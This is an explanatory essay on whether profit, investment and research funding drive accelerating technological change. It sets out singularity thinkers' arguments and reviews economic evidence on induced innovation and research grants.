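# Economic momentum as a driver of accelerating technological change

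## What do singularity thinkers say the economy does?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that it escapes human control and prediction. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity can mean a quantity reaching infinity in finite time. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to the creation of minds greater than human. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the singularity had begun.

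Many people who expect a singularity think the economy will play a large part in it. Companies compete by investing in better technology, then spend some of what they earn from it on further improvements. Economic momentum here means the claimed tendency of profit, investment and research spending to advance technology regardless of what any single actor chooses. Some proponents of the idea celebrate this momentum and others fear it. They also disagree, usually without noticing, about what kind of growth it produces.

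### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth happens at a constant percentage rate. Savings that earn 7 percent a year double roughly every ten years, and the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

If A is the level of technology, exponential growth is dA/dt = gA, with a fixed rate g. The simplest case of hyperbolic growth is dA/dt = cA². Its percentage growth rate is cA, so each doubling of A also doubles the growth rate and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next ones take 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. These times add up to twenty years, so A grows without limit as year twenty approaches.

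The double exponential falls between the two. Its growth rate grows exponentially over time, so it eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date. In the table, all three start with a doubling time of ten years, and the double exponential's growth rate doubles every decade.

| Doubling | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
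| 2nd | 10 years | 5.8 years | 5 years |
| 3rd | 10 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 5th | 10 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 months |
| 10th | 10 years | 1.4 years | 7 days |
| Time for all ten | 100 years | 35 years | just under 20 years |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | at 20 years |

Nothing physical reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve implies that the trend will stop before the date when the curve becomes infinite. The difference between the columns still matters when weighing evidence, because a century of steady 2 percent growth would fit the first column but would not support the third.

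Quantifying these claims requires two terms from economics. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, economists' usual measure of technology. If a country's combined inputs grow by 2 percent and its output by 3 percent, the remaining 1 percent counts as productivity growth. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If 10 percent more research money brings 5 percent more inventions, the elasticity is 0.5. Much of the argument about economic momentum depends on the size of a few elasticities.

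### Kurzweil's two loops

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the fullest statement of the economic claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which treats technology as an evolutionary process with two separate feedback loops. In the technological loop, engineers use one generation of tools to design the next, as chip designers do with computers, so better technology makes further research more productive. In the economic loop, a technology becomes more cost-effective, so people put more resources into improving it.

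Kurzweil wrote equations for the two loops, which show what he assumes about the economy. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = C₂V. Combining the two gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is simple exponential growth.

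His data did not look like that. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. So he brought in N, the total spending on computing, and let it grow exponentially too. Knowledge now follows dW/dt = C₂NV, and its percentage growth rate is C₁C₂N. The rate rises in step with spending, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil prints has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower. His assumptions, solved directly, do give the double exponential, and so does the curve he fits to the data.)

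In this model, all of the acceleration comes from rising spending, N. If N stays flat, growth is only exponential. Kurzweil writes that falling costs attract more resources, but his equations make spending rise with time alone. If he had made N proportional to V, so that spending followed results, knowledge would have grown at a rate proportional to its own square, and the model would have produced a true mathematical singularity at a finite date. He states explicitly, however, that growth rates in his singularity "remain finite", though extraordinarily large. The model also leaves out diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each improvement to need more effort than the last. It assumes that a given amount of computation always adds the same amount of knowledge.

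*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) devotes a section to the argument, titled "The Singularity as Economic Imperative". Kurzweil calls market competition "the primary force driving technology forward" and compares its role to that of survival in biological evolution. In his account, nobody has to aim at a singularity. Tens of thousands of projects, each with its own commercial justification, make some machine a little smaller or more precise, and together they produce the trend. To stop it, he writes, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every vestige of economic competition".

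Kurzweil says that when he started his company in 1974, high-tech venture deals in the United States came to less than $30 million a year, and that even in the technology recession of 2000 to 2003 they were almost a hundred times larger. This shows that investors' appetite grew, but not that invention grew with it. His figures for semiconductors are more useful. By his account, prices for a given performance fell 40 to 50 percent a year, yet the industry's revenues grew 17 percent a year for half a century. Customers must therefore have roughly doubled the amount of chip performance they bought every year. As long as demand grows that fast, the industry can keep cutting prices and still have more to spend on research, so the economic loop works in at least one industry.

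Kurzweil's economics has had readers in high places. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists the AI company heads Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who cite him as an influence. The post boils his macroeconomics down to three steps: labour productivity determines incomes, technical improvement determines labour productivity, and an AI able to do any human work could also improve itself, so improvement should accelerate. Every arrow in that summary runs from technology towards income. The "economic imperative" is the arrow running back, and it is much the less examined of the two. (Kurzweil also drew a growth forecast and an argument about share prices from his theory.)

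### Vinge and Joy on competition

Vinge gives the economy a narrower role. In his essay, progress speeds up because greater-than-human minds take it over. He thought that without such minds the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He used competition to explain why nobody could prevent the Singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, because each advance in automation brings such a great "economic, military, even artistic" advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competing humans would favour the dangerous version.

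This argument rests on incentives, and the only bans it mentions come from science fiction. It holds only if the advantage is large, rivals can seize it, and agreement among them fails. These conditions can vary from one technology to the next. Vinge was less fatalistic than his most quoted line suggests. He thought hardware progress might level off if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and that people could still influence how a singularity began.

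Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, saw the same pressure and wanted to resist it. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he observed that government laboratories had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, largely for military use. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, however, had obvious commercial uses, and corporations were pursuing them under the financial incentives and competitive pressure of global capitalism. Joy thought this made them harder to contain. He proposed "relinquishment", by which people would give up the most dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were possible but replied that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

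Joy and Kurzweil largely agree about what the market does. Joy's fear and Kurzweil's hope both depend on economic momentum being strong, so evidence that it is weak would count against both.

### Land, Andreessen and techno-capital

The British philosopher Nick Land took the idea furthest. His 1994 essay *Meltdown*, written in the style of cyberpunk fiction, describes the Earth as captured by a "technocapital singularity" that began with Renaissance trade and navigation. In it, "markets learn to manufacture intelligence" while political institutions try to keep up. The underlying argument is that machines have market value as substitutes for wages, so capital keeps replacing people until they are no longer needed. Epoch Magazine interprets Land as saying that states, empires and banks are surface effects, and that the real driver is economic and technical systems amplifying each other.

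In an essay included in Obsolete Capitalism (2017), Land describes uncompensated capitalism as a positive feedback in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, corrects drift and holds a process steady, and he notes that all equilibrium models work this way.

Land also proposed a specific curve, perhaps as a joke. *Meltdown* lists a series of thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap between dates halves each time, from 256 years down to one. This is hyperbolic growth in the strict sense, and the dates converge on 2012. The list illustrates runaway growth but isn't evidence for it, because Land attaches no measurement to any of the dates.

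Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, turned Land's term into a slogan for his industry. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he said he believed in a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that never ends and "spirals continuously upward" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune noted that he did not mention several hundred years of market crashes. A longer passage quoted by Gizmodo describes the mechanism: trade lets people specialise, which lowers prices and leaves buyers with money to spend, and because human wants are endless, entrepreneurs invent new things to sell them.

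Economists would recognise most of that, but none of it implies acceleration, because each step would work just as well in an economy growing at a steady 2 percent forever. Andreessen takes the idea of acceleration from Kurzweil's law. In a line that the Genetic Literacy Project reproduced, he calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to make sure that the law comes true. That call fits poorly with the idea of a machine that never ends, because people could choose not to propel it.

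The economist Robin Hanson offers a more sober version. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he made growth depend on the supply of investment capital and the demand for it. Technology determines the demand, and human nature determines the supply, because people would rather have things now and want a return for waiting. In the familiar slow mode, this impatience limits growth, so a market economy can run for centuries without runaway growth. In a second, fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson judged from historical trends that the switch to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half.

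### Good's explosion needs no market

The best-known argument for a singularity does not involve economics. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

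Good's argument is about the technological loop alone, which doesn't require anyone to buy or sell anything. A government laboratory on a fixed budget would be enough, provided the machine could improve itself with the equipment it already had. Good doesn't explain how the first self-improving machine comes to exist, or what happens if its successors need new factories, both of which would depend on money.

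Most real cases combine a technological loop with a commercial one. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson describes tools that help to make other tools, sometimes in a circle, and then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist deciding whether to back a company built on such a circle. That is a commercial decision about whether to pay for a technological improvement. An AI company that uses its own models to write its code, and sells access to them to pay for chips, runs both loops at once, so its progress alone would not show which loop was responsible.

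### Five links to test

The claim of economic momentum, then, is a chain, and its links can be tested one at a time.

1. Profit steers invention. Inventors and firms work on what they expect to sell. If so, a bigger market or a dearer raw material should change what people invent.
2. Money speeds invention. More research spending should bring more technology, and the elasticity between the two shows how much more.
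3. Finance supplies the money. Investors pay for projects years before there are any sales, so invention should suffer when they withdraw.
4. The results pay for more research. Income from each improvement has to cover the cost of finding the next, even as the next gets harder to find. Land and Andreessen take this for granted, and Kurzweil's equations skip it.
5. Nobody can stop it. Whoever holds back loses to whoever does not. Vinge's use of economics rests almost entirely here, and a profitable technology that people successfully gave up would count against him.

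The first three claims could all be sound even if change never accelerates. Only the mechanism in the fourth could turn growth into runaway growth, and only if the returns are large enough. The fifth is independent of the rest, because rivalry might make a technology impossible to refuse even if it arrives slowly.

### Other possible drivers

Technology and spending on it have long grown together, but this is weak evidence that profit caused the growth. At least four other factors could have had the same effect.

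Singularity thinkers also describe the state as a driver of technology, especially in war. Kurzweil uses five machines to mark the stages of computing, and governments were the customers for three of them: the calculators used in the 1890 US census, the relay machine that British codebreakers used against German ciphers, and the transistor computers used in the first space launches. Vinge mentions military advantage alongside economic advantage. Even Land, who sees the state as the enemy, describes it as racing against deregulated markets into cyberspace.

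Curiosity is another driver, and Kurzweil's own story counts against his thesis. The prologue of his 2005 book is about the thrill of inventing and does not mention profit. He decided at five to become an inventor, built a mechanical theatre at eight, and says he grew up with a veneration for human creativity as a kind of religion. In *The Singularity*, a piece for the website Edge, he says most inventors fail because the market's enabling forces are not yet in place, even when the invention works. If so, the market might select among the inventions that curiosity produces.

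Belief may also drive technology. Singularity writers' favourite example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science and critic of the singularity idea, argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to meet it. Kurzweil quotes much the same view from Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil then sets this view aside for a deeper explanation. If Isaac and Nordmann are right, the smoothness of the trend reflects a shared target, and a different target might have produced a different trend. Profit would still matter, since firms that missed the target expected to lose sales.

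The last factor is luck. Hanson writes in *Fund UberTool?* that chance sometimes creates conditions in which a group of tools improve one another unusually fast, but that these bursts usually fade. He counts at most three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect a law or a coincidence.

A government contract, an obsession, an industry road map and a lucky combination of tools would each produce the same rise in computing power. Finding out how much of the rise is due to profit requires looking for cases where profit changed and the other factors did not.

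## Do profits and prices decide what gets invented?

Economists call the first link in this chain induced innovation, meaning invention that responds to prices, market size or scarcity. They have had a theory of it since the 1930s, and more recently they have tested it with natural experiments. These are events outside the researcher's control that change one cause for some people or firms but not others, so researchers can measure its effect.

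### Scarce inputs and large markets

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention". Inventors look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive, so rising wages should bring labour-saving machines. W. E. G. Salter, an Australian economist, objected in 1960 that firms want to cut their total costs, and that a dollar saved on coal is worth as much to them as a dollar saved on wages. Expensive labour therefore does not in itself give them a reason to save labour in particular.

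The American economist Jacob Schmookler thought the size of the market mattered most. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), he described invention as an economic activity that people pursue for gain. He found that sales and invention went together, and argued that sales were mostly the cause.

The two accounts can conflict, because Hicks expected inventors to work on the scarce input and Schmookler expected them to work on whatever sells most. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, combined them. His *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001) added market size to the models that Hicks's followers had built in the 1960s, and his *Directed Technical Change* (2002) set out two opposing forces. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce inputs, because goods that depend on them fetch high prices. The market-size effect draws them towards plentiful inputs, because an invention earns more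 when there is more of the input to use it with.

The balance depends on how easily buyers can swap one input for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the relative use of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. In the simplest version of the model, if the supply of one input relative to the other grows by a factor of R, then in the long run the relative quality of the technology for using it changes by a factor of R^(σ−1), and the input's relative price by a factor of R^(σ−2). The table shows the results when the relative supply doubles.

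| σ | Relative technology | Relative price if nobody invents anything | Relative price after invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.25 | × 0.35 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.63 | × 0.71 |
| 3 | × 4 | × 0.79 | × 2 |

When σ is 0.5, a factory needs the inputs together, like nuts and bolts. If nuts become plentiful, the shortage of bolts limits production, so inventors look for ways to use fewer bolts. When σ is above 1, the inputs can stand in for each other, and inventors improve the plentiful one. When σ is above 2, they improve it so much that its relative price ends up higher than before it became plentiful. In every row, invention makes the plentiful input's relative price higher than it would otherwise have been, since even a machine that saves bolts increases the demand for nuts. In *Directed Technological Change*, a set of lecture slides, Acemoglu (2016) expects the market-size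 effect to be stronger than the price effect in many cases.

### Drugs for an ageing population

Invention could be causing the sales in Schmookler's correlation, since good products create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the American baby boom. As the boomers moved from youth into middle age, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical research.

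Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held that spending pattern fixed and let only the population's ages and incomes change between 1970 and 2000. This gave them a measure of each category's "potential" market that new drugs could hardly affect. They then compared this measure with the drugs that the US regulator approved.

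When the potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new drugs rose by about 6 percent including generic copies, and by about 4 percent without them. The number of drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States rose by 4 to 6 percent. These large effects are more plausible because actual sales also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in the potential market. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn caution that the additional drugs may have been less useful than the rest.

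Drugs are usually approved 10 to 15 years after research begins, yet approvals kept pace with the current market. This suggests that companies planned ahead and started developing treatments for baby boomers' middle-age ailments 10 to 20 years early.

Pierre Dubois and colleagues found a weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), with an elasticity substantially below one-half. They calculated that, at the average market size, one more new drug requires an additional $1.8 billion of revenue over a patent's life. This estimate and the higher one both support the claim that profit steers invention, but they imply very different amounts of invention for the same money. Doubling the market doubles the number of new drugs if the elasticity is one, but adds only 41 percent if it is one-half.

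The market in these studies consists of people who can pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little malaria research because most people with the disease are poor.

### Cotton, energy and cars

The American Civil War provides a test of whether inventors focus on scarce or plentiful inputs. In 1860 British mills got 77 percent of their imported cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, British cotton output fell by as much as half and the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier than American cotton and had small seeds that clung to the fibre.

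Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, found that inventors worked on Indian cotton during the war, although Hicks's theory might lead one to expect them to look for ways to save American cotton. He compared patents for the three types of machine that dealt with Indian cotton's seeds and dirt to patents for 19 other types of preparing and spinning machinery. During the war, patents for the three types roughly tripled relative to the others. Their share of the total rose from between 4 and 6 percent to more than 15 percent, then fell back to 6 percent by 1867. To see whether chance could explain this, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible groups of three machine types, and hardly any showed so large an increase.

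The inventions seem to have worked. By Hanlon's rough estimate, the mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16 to 18 percent by 1866–68. The relative price of Indian cotton fell early in the war, but from late 1862 it recovered to its pre-war level or higher, even though Indian cotton was now far more plentiful relative to American. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively plentiful, but their share of the market was too small to attract many inventors, and their relative prices stayed low. The recovery in the Indian price fits the bottom row of the table, but estimates of σ for Indian and American cotton range from just under 2 to more than 5, so it isn't certain that this case belongs there.

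Inventors also responded to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both raised energy patents' share of all American patents. But patents in most of the fields he studied peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981, as Popp (1999) noted in the working-paper version. Popp suspected diminishing returns to research, since inventors had already taken the easier opportunities. A loss of political interest is an unlikely explanation, because government support for energy research was at its highest when patenting began to decline. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, concluded that a price rise should cause an immediate increase in research, but not necessarily a lasting one.

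The best evidence on fuel comes from cars. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed about 3,400 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles "clean" and patents for internal combustion engines "dirty". Fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers sell in different places, so each firm faced its own average fuel price. The researchers estimated that price by weighting each country's fuel price by the firm's patents there before 1986, with an adjustment for the size of each economy. For a firm with 20 American patents and 10 German ones, American fuel prices would count about twice as much as German ones before that adjustment.

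Aghion and colleagues found that a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The result for dirty patents is more robust. When they used fuel taxes instead of prices, the effect on clean patents fell to about 4 percent, and under one alternative statistical method it was too small to distinguish from zero. The short-run response was much larger than Popp's estimate for energy technologies in general, which Aghion and colleagues report as a 0.6 percent increase in the share of patents for a 10 percent price rise.

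These effects show that prices steer invention, but not that they speed it up. The average firm in the car study produced about 0.08 clean patents a year and 0.23 dirty ones. At these averages, the main estimates imply that a 10 percent fuel price rise adds 0.008 clean patents per firm and removes 0.013 dirty ones, so total patenting falls slightly. Engineers also kept improving air conditioners, but their progress shifted from lowering the price to raising efficiency. In research that Acemoglu and Linn describe, Richard Newell and colleagues found that the typical model sold by Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, it became much more efficient but hardly cheaper.

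### What demand leaves out

In an influential 1979 paper, the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg argued that many studies crediting demand for invention had confused demand with need. Demand, in economics, is the amount people will buy at each price. Human needs are almost unlimited, so a researcher can find a need behind any successful invention after the fact. Need alone doesn't explain why an invention appeared when it did, or why other needs went unmet. Explaining that also requires knowing what science and engineering had made possible.

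The later natural experiments answer part of this criticism. They measure changes in what customers would pay and compare technologies over time, so fixed differences in scientific difficulty cannot explain the result. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the flow of new drugs depends on the size of the market multiplied by the productivity of research. If research is unproductive enough, even a huge market will lead to no new drugs. Popp found that prices and the state of knowledge both mattered, and that leaving out the state of knowledge made the effect of prices look smaller than it was.

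Research funded for one purpose can also lead to a product with another. Acemoglu and Linn note that Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and angina, after a clinical trial revealed an unexpected side effect.

Past research also shapes new research, which economists call path dependence. Aghion and colleagues found this both within firms and between them. A firm with a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents went on to produce about 5.6 percent more dirty patents but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. In the countries where a firm's inventors worked, 10 percent more clean research by other firms was associated with 2.7 percent more clean patents at that firm. A technology with a head start can therefore keep attracting research after its original commercial advantage has gone, which helps maintain momentum in an established direction and makes that direction harder to change.

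### Research that pays too late

Some research has a large market and good scientific prospects but takes too long to become profitable. Cancer drugs are a useful example because a company must normally show that a new drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when patients survive for years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company funded a 3-year trial for patients with advanced disease, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for patients with early disease.

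Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread through the body, where about 10 percent of patients survive five years. Just over 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, where about 70 percent survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life at stake barely changed the pattern.

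Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, so Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a faster measure of success than survival. Among these, longer survival was not associated with less research. They also found that long delays reduced both publicly and privately funded research, but private research significantly more.

Budish and colleagues propose two reasons. Companies may be too impatient, and a patent usually starts running when the company files it, so a long trial uses up years of protection before the first sale. The evidence does not show which matters more. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

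Profit rewards inventions that customers will pay for soon, which may not be the ones that would benefit them most. For economic momentum to carry work toward a distant goal, however valuable, there must be either products to sell along the way or a funder willing to wait.

### Which AI does the market reward?

In artificial intelligence, the market-size effect seems to favour machines that can do any job. A new drug treats one disease, but a model that can write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions earns money from many industries, and its developer has to train it only once. When Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, launched in 2025, it used total wages to measure the potential market. It estimated them at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

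The wage bill overstates what AI companies could earn. If AI did all of today's work at a tenth of the cost, and competition passed the savings on to customers, AI companies would earn $6 trillion rather than $60 trillion, unless customers bought much more work at the lower price. That would still be an enormous market. Mowery and Rosenberg's criticism applies here too. Employers have wanted cheaper labour for centuries, so the size of the wage bill can't explain why companies began to build general AI when they did, though it can explain why they rushed in once the research looked feasible.

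In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Acemoglu and fellow economist Pascual Restrepo argue that companies put too much effort into AI that takes over workers' existing tasks and too little into AI that creates new tasks for people. For example, software could help teachers tailor lessons to each pupil, which would give teachers more to do. They blame several distortions, including the leading technology companies' enthusiasm for automation and a US tax system that favours equipment over labour.

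To see how the tax distortion works, suppose a worker earns $25 an hour and the employer pays another $5 in tax. A machine that does the same job for $28 an hour saves the employer $2 an hour, even though it uses more resources than the worker's time is worth. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that replace workers without raising productivity much.

Acemoglu and Restrepo largely agree with Mechanize that the market currently rewards replacing labour. They disagree about how much society gains from this and whether it has to continue. The size of the gain matters for economic momentum because a machine that saves $2 an hour adds little to the income that could pay for further research. The car study supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that the trend doesn't have to continue. Fuel taxes changed what engineers worked on, so taxes on labour and equipment might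 do the same. Mechanize's founders consider full automation inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than saying it would be profitable.

Hicks's price mechanism could also slow automation. In a 2018 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation makes labour cheaper relative to capital. Replacing the next worker then saves less, and inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable. This effect lasts only while there are tasks that people can do and machines can't, so full automation would end it.

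Companies have so far sold chatbots, coding assistants and agents on the way to more general AI, so they did not have to wait 18 years for their first customer. This has spared them the choice between general AI and narrow products that sell sooner, where the cancer evidence might suggest they would choose the narrow products. Delay may be a greater obstacle to the AI that Acemoglu and Restrepo want. A school that uses software to reorganise teaching has to retrain its staff and change its timetable before it sees results, while a company that automates its customer service can cut costs as soon as the software works. If so, companies seeking quick profits would favour replacing labour, at least where the technology fits into existing jobs.

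Customers did not set OpenAI's goal of building artificial general intelligence. Its charter defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which measures success by the labour market. But OpenAI adopted that definition in 2018, when it was still a non-profit and two years from releasing its first commercial product.

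## Does research funding produce more invention, and who supplies it?

Donors paid for OpenAI's first years because it had nothing to sell. A lot of research begins with money from donors or governments. Economists' standard explanation is that a company can rarely keep all the benefits of what it discovers.

### Why companies spend too little on research

A knowledge spillover is a benefit of research that reaches people who did not pay for the research. Rivals can read a company's patents, take its products apart or hire its engineers, and their use of an idea does not stop others from using it. The American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow argued around 1960 that firms in a competitive market would therefore spend too little on research, above all on basic research, whose uses nobody can foresee.

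*Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) cites typical estimates that additional research earns 7 to 15 percent a year for the company that pays for it and 30 to 50 percent for society as a whole. For example, a $1 million project might bring $400,000 a year in benefits, of which the company keeps $100,000. A company that can earn 12 percent elsewhere will turn the project down, even though it returns 40 percent to society.

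Competition can also lead companies to overspend on research. Several may race for the same patent, and some of the winner's profit is business taken from the losers. The estimates suggest that underspending is the larger problem on average, though not necessarily in every field.

Spillovers both weaken and strengthen economic momentum. They reduce the profit motive, because the inventor keeps only part of the gain. But each discovery also makes other people's research more productive, and without spillovers every company would have to discover everything for itself.

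### Who pays for research?

In 2024, companies carried out 73 percent of research and development (R&D) in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, up from 67 percent in 2010, according to OECD (2026). These shares are based on who did the research, and governments funded some of the companies' work.

R&D spending in the OECD grew by 2.6 percent after inflation in both 2023 and 2024. It has stayed at 2.7 percent of GDP since 2020, so it has grown about as fast as the OECD economies. China is catching up quickly, and in 2024 it and the United States each spent about $1 trillion, adjusted for price differences.

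Since the 1960s, business has replaced the federal government as the larger funder of research in the United States. Federal research funding peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 and fell to 0.63 percent in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), a brief from the statistics centre of the National Science Foundation. Business funding was below 1 percent of GDP throughout the 1960s and reached 2.54 percent in 2024.

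Government research spending nearly doubled after inflation over that period, while business spending and the economy grew much faster. The mix of recipients changed more than the total, as this table of NCSES figures shows.

| Who did the federally funded research | 1964 (billions of 2017 dollars) | 2024 (billions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 44.6 | 28.3 |
| Federal laboratories | 26.2 | 63.7 |
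| Universities and colleges | 6.1 | 45.6 |
| Others | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Total | 78.4 | 148.2 |

In 1964 more than half of federal research money went to companies, many of them building missiles, aircraft and spacecraft. Today most of it goes to federal laboratories and universities. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, paying for 40.6 percent of the US total in 2024, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. So the government has kept funding the research whose benefits spill over most to others, which theory predicts companies will do too little of.

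Government research budgets across the OECD fell by 4.1 percent after inflation in 2024, and the US budget fell by 7.9 percent in 2025. Governments also influence which research gets done, as markets do, but they respond to different pressures. In 2024, OECD governments cut funding for energy and environmental research by 8 percent and raised funding for defence research by 1.2 percent, with much larger defence increases in Japan and the European Union.

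### Comparing winners with near-winners

Well-funded fields produce more inventions, but funders also choose fields that look promising, so the correlation alone does not show that the money helped. To isolate the effect of funding, economists compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely lost. The two groups are much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the money.

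Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, applied this idea to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute funds those assigned to it in order of rank until its budget runs out. A research area with 20 applications close to the funding cutoff can expect about 10 to win. If 13 win, the area has received three extra grants by luck, worth about $5 million at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding. They linked grants to the scientific papers they supported, and then to company patents that cited those papers or similar work.

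An additional $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a study of only the intended disease would have missed them.

Public money can also crowd out private money, if companies stop paying for research that the government will now fund. If that had fully happened, total company patents in these areas would not have risen. The windfall estimate is imprecise, ranging from about zero to more than five patents. A simpler comparison that adjusts for disease, scientific field and year, but does not use the windfalls, gives 3.2 patents with much less uncertainty.

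The same results imply an elasticity of patents with respect to funding of 0.44 using the windfall estimate and 0.53 using the simpler comparison. If a research area's budget doubled, the first would mean 36 percent more patents and the second 44 percent more.

Small companies responded strongly to small grants. The US Department of Energy holds grant competitions for firms with new energy technologies. Each competition has about 11 applicants and usually one or two winners, and officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win. The economist Sabrina Howell compared firms on either side of the cut-off, first in a doctoral paper and then in a 2017 article. In the doctoral paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), she found that an early-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

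The effect on patents is less certain, because estimates differ so widely that only the direction is secure. Howell weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, a rough measure of importance. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite her 2017 article as showing an increase of at least 30 percent. A later evaluation for the department, Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, reports an increase of about 250 percent. The evaluation also found that winners had about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would have had otherwise.

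More money did not bring proportionally better results. Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which had no detectable effect on employment or revenue and increased patenting much less per dollar than the first. One likely reason, according to Howell, is that the strongest companies had left the programme. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that almost 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and that a disproportionate number of these had already attracted venture capital.

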